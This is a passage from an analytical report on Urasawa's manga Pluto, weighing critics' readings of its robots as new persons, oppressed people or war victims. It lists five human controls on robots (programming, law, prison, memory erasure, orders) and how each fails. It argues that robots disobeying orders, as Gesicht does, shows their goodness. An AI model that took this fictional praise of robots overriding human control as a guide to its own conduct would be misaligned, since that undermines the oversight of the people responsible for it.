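So hatred wakes both minds, but it doesn't determine what they do afterwards. The Comics Journal attributes the difference to Gesicht's state of mind when he died, because his chip passed on his peace along with his anger. Comic Pusher adds that Atom also received Epsilon's sorrow. Atom already had a character and people who loved him, while Abullah's robot had no previous identity. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which differences mattered.

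Tenma's claim that only painful emotions will work has weaker support, since he never tries anything else. Atom's childhood also counts against it, because soon after Tenma first brought him to life, Atom was enjoying his dinner and talking about a butterfly in a book, with no sign of hatred. Tenma could reply that Atom's mind needed a bias only after it was damaged. Comic Pusher suspects that Tenma's view comes from his own life, because he built Atom out of anger and grief.

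### Gesicht refuses an order

Gesicht makes his own choice about Pluto before Atom does. According to Comic Pusher, when he refuses Europol's order to destroy Pluto, his superiors can't understand why a robot who once killed a human would spare this murderer. Gesicht knows about Sahad and sees that Pluto is no longer threatening him. Mercy isn't his only reason, since he also has to make a deal with Abullah to save Hoffman's life.

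Gesicht had already broken the ban by killing Haas's brother. The ban doesn't help him with this decision, because it would allow him to obey the order. He disobeys it and then resigns, a step Comic Pusher says no robot had ever taken.

Humans in the story control robots in five ways, and each fails at least once:

- **Programming** gives way to Gesicht's rage, and it doesn't restrain Abullah because he thinks he is human.
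- **Law** depends on the police to report crimes, and Europol concealed one.
- **Prison** holds Brau for eight years, until he has a reason to leave.
- **Memory erasure** leaves Gesicht with nightmares, and it does nothing about the dead man's body or the cancelled booking.
- **Orders** fail when a robot disagrees with them, as Epsilon did before the war and Gesicht does with Pluto.

The ban is still useful despite these failures. Robots work in homes, schools and police forces, and only three of them, Brau, Gesicht and Abullah, seem to have overcome their programming and killed a human. Few human societies could match that record. But the failures occur among the most advanced minds, so the ban works best on the robots that could do the least damage. Tenma says that Brau's mind is the only one comparable to Atom's.

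### Would a robot that could not kill be good?

The answer given here is this report's own analysis, not a character's argument. If the ban had worked perfectly, a robot's record of never killing anyone would not be evidence of its character, because it would have had no choice. Better evidence comes from the times when a robot could have killed and chose not to. Gesicht, Epsilon and Atom each had Pluto at their mercy and spared him, though neither law nor programming protected him. Those choices show that they were good, which obeying Article 13 could not show.

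One objection is that some good people are also unable to kill, and a person who finds murder unthinkable is no worse than one who considers it and decides against it. But a robot's inability to kill is part of its character if it comes from what the robot cares about, while an inability that comes from a device that dampens emotion may vanish when the device fails, as Gesicht's did.

But a constraint can be worth having even if it doesn't make a robot good. If Gesicht's programming had held, Haas's brother would have lived to stand trial for murdering robot children. Mercy can also go badly wrong, as it did when Epsilon spared Pluto.

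## How critics read the robots: new persons, oppressed people or victims of war

Critics have read the robots in *Pluto* as a new kind of person, as an oppressed people and as casualties of the Iraq War, sometimes all in the same essay. The choice of reading affects the robots' moral status, meaning whether their interests count for their own sake, because a reader who treats a robot as a symbol of somebody else doesn't have to ask what people owe the robot.

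### New persons

Baba (2007), writing about two years before the last chapter came out, sorts the robots of earlier fiction into two groups. Some are artificial people, whom everybody fears like Frankenstein's monster. Others are machines such as tanks and powered suits, which extend a human body and count as tools. The robots in *Pluto* fit neither group. They look human, have feelings and don't age, so he calls them "new humans". He distinguishes them by their attachment to life. A robot in a car factory doesn't fear death, while these robots have families and dread losing them.

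Baba also thinks that memory makes them human. He argues that stored data have no order or priority, whereas these robots tell their past as a story that leads up to the present. That seems right, but he adds that their memory fades with time, which doesn't fit the plot. In the same article he quotes a scientist who tells Gesicht that humans forget what they can't bear, while a robot's memories stay clear until somebody erases them. Europol created the gap in Gesicht's memory. The false memory of a holiday in Spain isn't blurred either, and Baba himself observes that the photographs make the couple suspicious because they are too specific. He may not have known in 2007 how Gesicht lost his memories, but he did know the scientist's explanation.

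The mistake barely weakens his main claim, since a being can matter morally without forgetting as humans do. Perfect memory even lets robots suffer in a way humans are mostly spared, because time doesn't dull what they remember. In *Year One* (2012), a collection of essays on comics by Albertson, Baker and colleagues, the critic Peter Wilkins quotes North No. 2, who admits to destroying "tens of thousands of my own kind" and says that every one of those killings keeps replaying in his artificial brain.

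Jeffrey Gustafson, who writes the blog Comic Pusher, makes a stronger claim than Baba. He says the robots' feelings begin as mimicry and turn into "actual human emotion", leaving them human in everything but what their bodies are made of. He called them an alien species in an early draft, but dropped the phrase because humans designed the robots' minds, which reflect their designers. His best evidence is the robots' grief. Robby's widow has no face to show it with, and Helena breaks down in tears only after she has handed over her husband's memory chip. He also points to Sahad's paintings of abstract flowers, because robots can copy a memory exactly and so shouldn't be capable of abstraction.

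A conversation that Park quotes makes Gustafson's claim look too strong. Gesicht tells Atom that he really seems to be enjoying his ice cream. Atom replies that after pretending for a long time he finally got what "delicious" means, but that he still doesn't understand the sensation humans talk about. He reports a feeling without claiming that it is the same as a human's. Tenma generalises the idea in a line that ArtReview quotes: "What starts as imitation soon becomes real." If Atom does enjoy the ice cream, his enjoyment matters whether or not a human would recognise it.

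A sceptic could answer that Atom has only become very good at pretending, and nobody could settle the matter by watching him eat. With Gesicht, readers have more to go on, because the manga shows them his nightmares and private thoughts, including his surprise at being overcome with emotion when Atom waves goodbye. Its creators have decided that Gesicht has an inner life, but the humans around him have to guess whether he does.

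Both Baba and Gustafson connect the robots' development with pain. In Baba's account, Hercules tells Gesicht that he learned what the intent to kill is when he saw mountains of robot corpses in the war. Recognising that intent in himself gave him sympathy for others, and he could no longer destroy his opponents. "Don't you think we are evolving?" he asks. Baba traces the idea to *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which introduced the word "robot" and in which robots say that fear and pain have changed them into different beings. Hercules's case is hard to reconcile with Tenma's theory of hatred, since the violence left him reluctant to repeat it.

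Park draws a much bleaker conclusion from Brau 1589, arguing that since humans can kill humans and robots cannot, a robot that does so must already have evolved into a human. Because Ochanomizu says that Brau had no defect, Park adds that the perfect human being is a murderer. Gustafson nearly agrees. When Atom asks whether being human means killing, Gustafson replies that "the answer is yes", though he says that being human also means loving and grieving.

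Park's conclusion doesn't follow. Tigers can kill humans, and that doesn't make them human. If robots supposedly can't kill and Brau did, this shows only that the rule about robots has an exception. The absence of a defect in Brau doesn't support the conclusion either, because a machine that works perfectly can still do something its makers never intended. The suggestion that killing made Brau human comes from Atom, who only raises it as a question.

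Park could make the weaker claim that Brau acted for his own reasons and that doing so is part of being a person. But killing is only one of many ways to act for one's own reasons. Gesicht also does so when he refuses to destroy Pluto, though Pluto is a robot and Park is talking about killing humans. Gesicht's protection of Adolf Haas is a better example, because the ban had already failed to stop him once and he still hated Haas's brother. On Park's argument, Gesicht became human when he shot the brother, and nothing he did afterwards made any difference to that.

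Park doesn't really believe this either. He ends the same paper by praising Gesicht's love and forgiveness as signs of a "new humanity" ethically superior to the old one. Park takes the phrase from Gustafson, who makes the milder prediction that a future humanity will consist of people and robots, "both children of men in their own way".

The argument also doesn't apply to Robita, the adopted robot child, who never hurt anyone. Haas's brother certainly wronged Robita, whether or not Robita was capable of murder. That capacity may matter when others decide whether to blame a robot, but it doesn't affect whether they can wrong one.

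In The Comics Journal, Craig Fischer gives a reason to stop measuring robots against humans. In Tezuka's first Atom story, Tenma is disappointed because the boy prefers geometric cubes to flowers. Urasawa and Nagasaki reverse this by making Atom tidy and fond of butterflies, and Tenma rejects him because his dead son, Tobio, was neither. Tenma also reasons that a faithful copy would hate him, as he believes Tobio did. Fischer argues that Tenma would have gained a loving son if he had stopped looking for a copy. Since Atom fails the comparison partly because he is more affectionate than Tobio, the comparison itself must be at fault.

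### Oppressed people

In a footnote, Park compares the law on robot rights with the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, and the law's opponents with the Ku Klux Klan. Park doesn't develop the idea, but KR's costume shows that the resemblance to the Klan is deliberate. The events match too, since in both cases the law changes and a secret society uses terror against those who exercise their new rights, such as the robot judge in Pluto.

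Gustafson looks for slavery in how people treat robots rather than in the law. In Comic Pusher's *An Exploration and Analysis of Humanity, Subjective Reality, and War* (2013), the second part of his essay, he points out that Tenma sold Atom to a circus. He compares Gesicht finding Robita in the dump to someone finding a living human child in a pile of corpses, and he reads the adoption as a comment on everything from slavery to genocide. That reading is too broad to explain much, but he is right to emphasize money, because the rubbish collector treated a child as property by trying to sell Robita. It is unclear whether the International Robot Laws allow such sales.

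Wilkins reads Duncan's treatment of the robot North No. 2 as racist. When North No. 2 tries to play, Duncan shouts that the piano wasn't designed to be touched by a weapon of mass destruction, and then, "Your kind can't make music!!" Wilkins argues that racism depends on a definition of the human being, because anyone outside the definition is no longer guaranteed decent treatment. No performance, however good, could change Duncan's mind, because he has already decided that whatever a robot plays is data without true feeling.

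Wilkins finds it ironic that Duncan trusts the piano as authentic but beats it with his fist and nearly takes an axe to it, while North No. 2, a war machine, plays it delicately. Wilkins compares the robot with Wilfred Owen and Siegfried Sassoon, soldiers who wrote poems about the First World War. His argument is a problem for Baba and Gustafson. If the harm comes from treating only humans decently, then promoting robots to "new humans" keeps that condition and lets some robots meet it. Atom would benefit most because he passes for a boy, while Robby's widow might not benefit because she has a metal head.

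But Duncan's insult is partly true, because North No. 2 really is a weapon of mass destruction. This is the most serious problem for the analogy with slavery. People have grounds to fear Hercules, whereas racists who called freed slaves a menace were lying. Taken strictly, the analogy would make the bigots' fear reasonable. Engineers also built robots for particular jobs and put a ban on killing into their minds, which no slaveholder could do to a slave.

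The comparison with oppressed people holds up better for ordinary robots. Only a few robots are weapons on the scale of Hercules, but KR opposes them all, and blaming a robot judge for what Hercules could do is a familiar kind of prejudice. Danger may also justify precautions without changing anyone's moral status. An army can take away a soldier's rifle and still regard him as a person. The great robots can't hand in their weapons so easily, because the weapons are part of their bodies, and the history of abolition is no guide to that problem.

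Baba says the story is not "a mere satire on class society". He is right at least about class, because the plot often reverses the usual roles. Haas, the bigot, grew up destitute, while some of the robots he resents are sporting celebrities. The word "mere" still allows a comparison with human oppression, but that comparison doesn't cover everything in the story, such as the memory chips. When Robby's widow inserts her husband's chip, she puts her hand to her heart and says that he is right there. Gustafson thinks humans normally experience nothing like this, and no human minority has had to wonder who owns such a chip.

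Román (2024), in *La reflexión ética de la sociedad japonesa*, a survey of robots and AI in manga and anime, calls *Pluto* a metaphor for racism, xenophobia and social inequality. She also says that its machines have the same rights as humans. If both statements are true, the metaphor must be about prejudice that persists after legal reform. That reading fits the story better than one about slavery, as the disposal of Robby's body shows.

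Román suggests another basis for respecting robots. In Shinto, a spirit can inhabit a tree, a sword or a craftsman's tool, and she reports that priests often consecrate machinery. On that view, a robot wouldn't have to resemble a human to deserve respect. Ochanomizu acts as if he held a similar belief when he struggles to repair a discarded, obsolete robot dog. But Tenma, who sold Atom, and Superintendent Tawashi, who insults him, are Japanese too, so national tradition can't explain much here.

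### Victims of war

Gustafson notes that *Pluto* uses the real names of countries, except for America and Iraq. He thinks the invented names left Urasawa free to be as angry as he liked about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fischer also treats the real war as a "double" of the fictional one and reads the book as an attack on American imperialism.

Jamie Sutcliffe, who wrote the ArtReview essay, notes that Tezuka named Atom after his power source, and that the cheerful robot boy helped improve the image of nuclear energy in a country that had suffered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the same period President Eisenhower was promoting civilian reactors under the slogan "Atoms for Peace". *Pluto* turns that hopeful figure into a potential weapon of mass destruction, with the "War on Terror" in the background.

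The parallel with Iraq is loose in places, and Gustafson explains well where it fails. Near the end of the story, the Thracian president admits that he really went to war because Thracia lagged behind in robotics and couldn't match Persia's robot army. Persia has nothing equivalent to Iraq's oil. Gustafson also says the accusation against Persia turned out to be partly true, because it did produce robots of mass destruction, including Pluto and the robot with Abullah's mind.

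The order of events weakens that last point. The robot with Abullah's mind woke up during the invasion, and Abullah rebuilt the gentle Sahad as Pluto afterwards, so the inspectors seem to have been right to report no weapons. By invading, Thracia gave Abullah the hatred and the motive to create them. This is a harsher judgment on the war than a direct copy of Iraq would have allowed.

Banu Adikara focuses more on how governments win public support for war. In *Agitasi Sebelum Invasi* (2026), a feature in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, Adikara argues that wars begin long before the first shot, with speeches, news reports and rumours that give the public an enemy to hate. Adikara's examples are Nazi propaganda against Jews, the radio broadcasts that stirred up the Rwandan genocide, and the claims about Iraqi weapons before 2003.

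Thracia's charge against Persia clearly resembles the claims about Iraq. Nazi and Rwandan propaganda is closer to KR's, because it turned people against their neighbours. Thracia tells the world that Persia's robots are a threat, and KR plans to use Gesicht to tell the public the same about robots in general. Adikara's theme connects the war with the campaign against robot rights, which critics who focus on Iraq tend to treat separately.

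Critics who call the robots victims of the war have plenty of evidence. Loveridge sees the same post-traumatic stress in war orphans and in a robot weapon. Gustafson describes Hercules's memory of a robot that kept trying to wash blood off its hands, although there was none because its victims were robots. When Brando asks Mont Blanc how many he has killed, Mont Blanc says only "A lot", which is strangely vague for a machine with a perfect memory.

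But calling the robots victims of the war leaves out the killing they did in it. A Persian father whose children died in the bombing screams at Gesicht, who is there with the "peace-keeping" forces. Epsilon refused to fight, so at least one of the great robots could say no, and the others can't put all the blame on their orders, even if they believed they were liberating people.

If *Pluto* is really about war, robot rights might be only a means of writing about it. Sutcliffe leans towards this view, describing *Pluto* as mainly about human agency and the wish for a more peaceful and equal world. Sutcliffe compares the wiping of robots' memories to the way people in Europe and America have grown used to their governments' interventions and forgotten them. The comparison is striking, but it makes the injury to Gesicht a lesson for someone else. There is some support for treating robot rights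 as secondary to war. Urasawa and Nagasaki both said the story was about war, and even Gustafson, who considers robot rights important, admits that the book touches only lightly on the robot rights movement.

Much of the story has nothing to do with Iraq, however. Haas's father lost his job to an assembly line, and Robby died on an ordinary police job. The antiwar theme also depends on the robots' moral status. The robot at the washbasin is disturbing only if the machines it destroyed were persons. A reader who thinks of them as equipment would see only scrap around Mont Blanc, and no reason for Mont Blanc to be upset.

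Baba reads the robot soldiers literally rather than as symbols. He wrote in 2007 that the United States had been developing an army of autonomous robots since the attacks of September 2001, and he read the manga as a depiction of future wars. He says the ideal machine soldier does its duty without regard for its own life and also has the judgement to pick the best option as a battle changes, but in *Pluto* the robots with the best judgement are the ones who return from war with nightmares.
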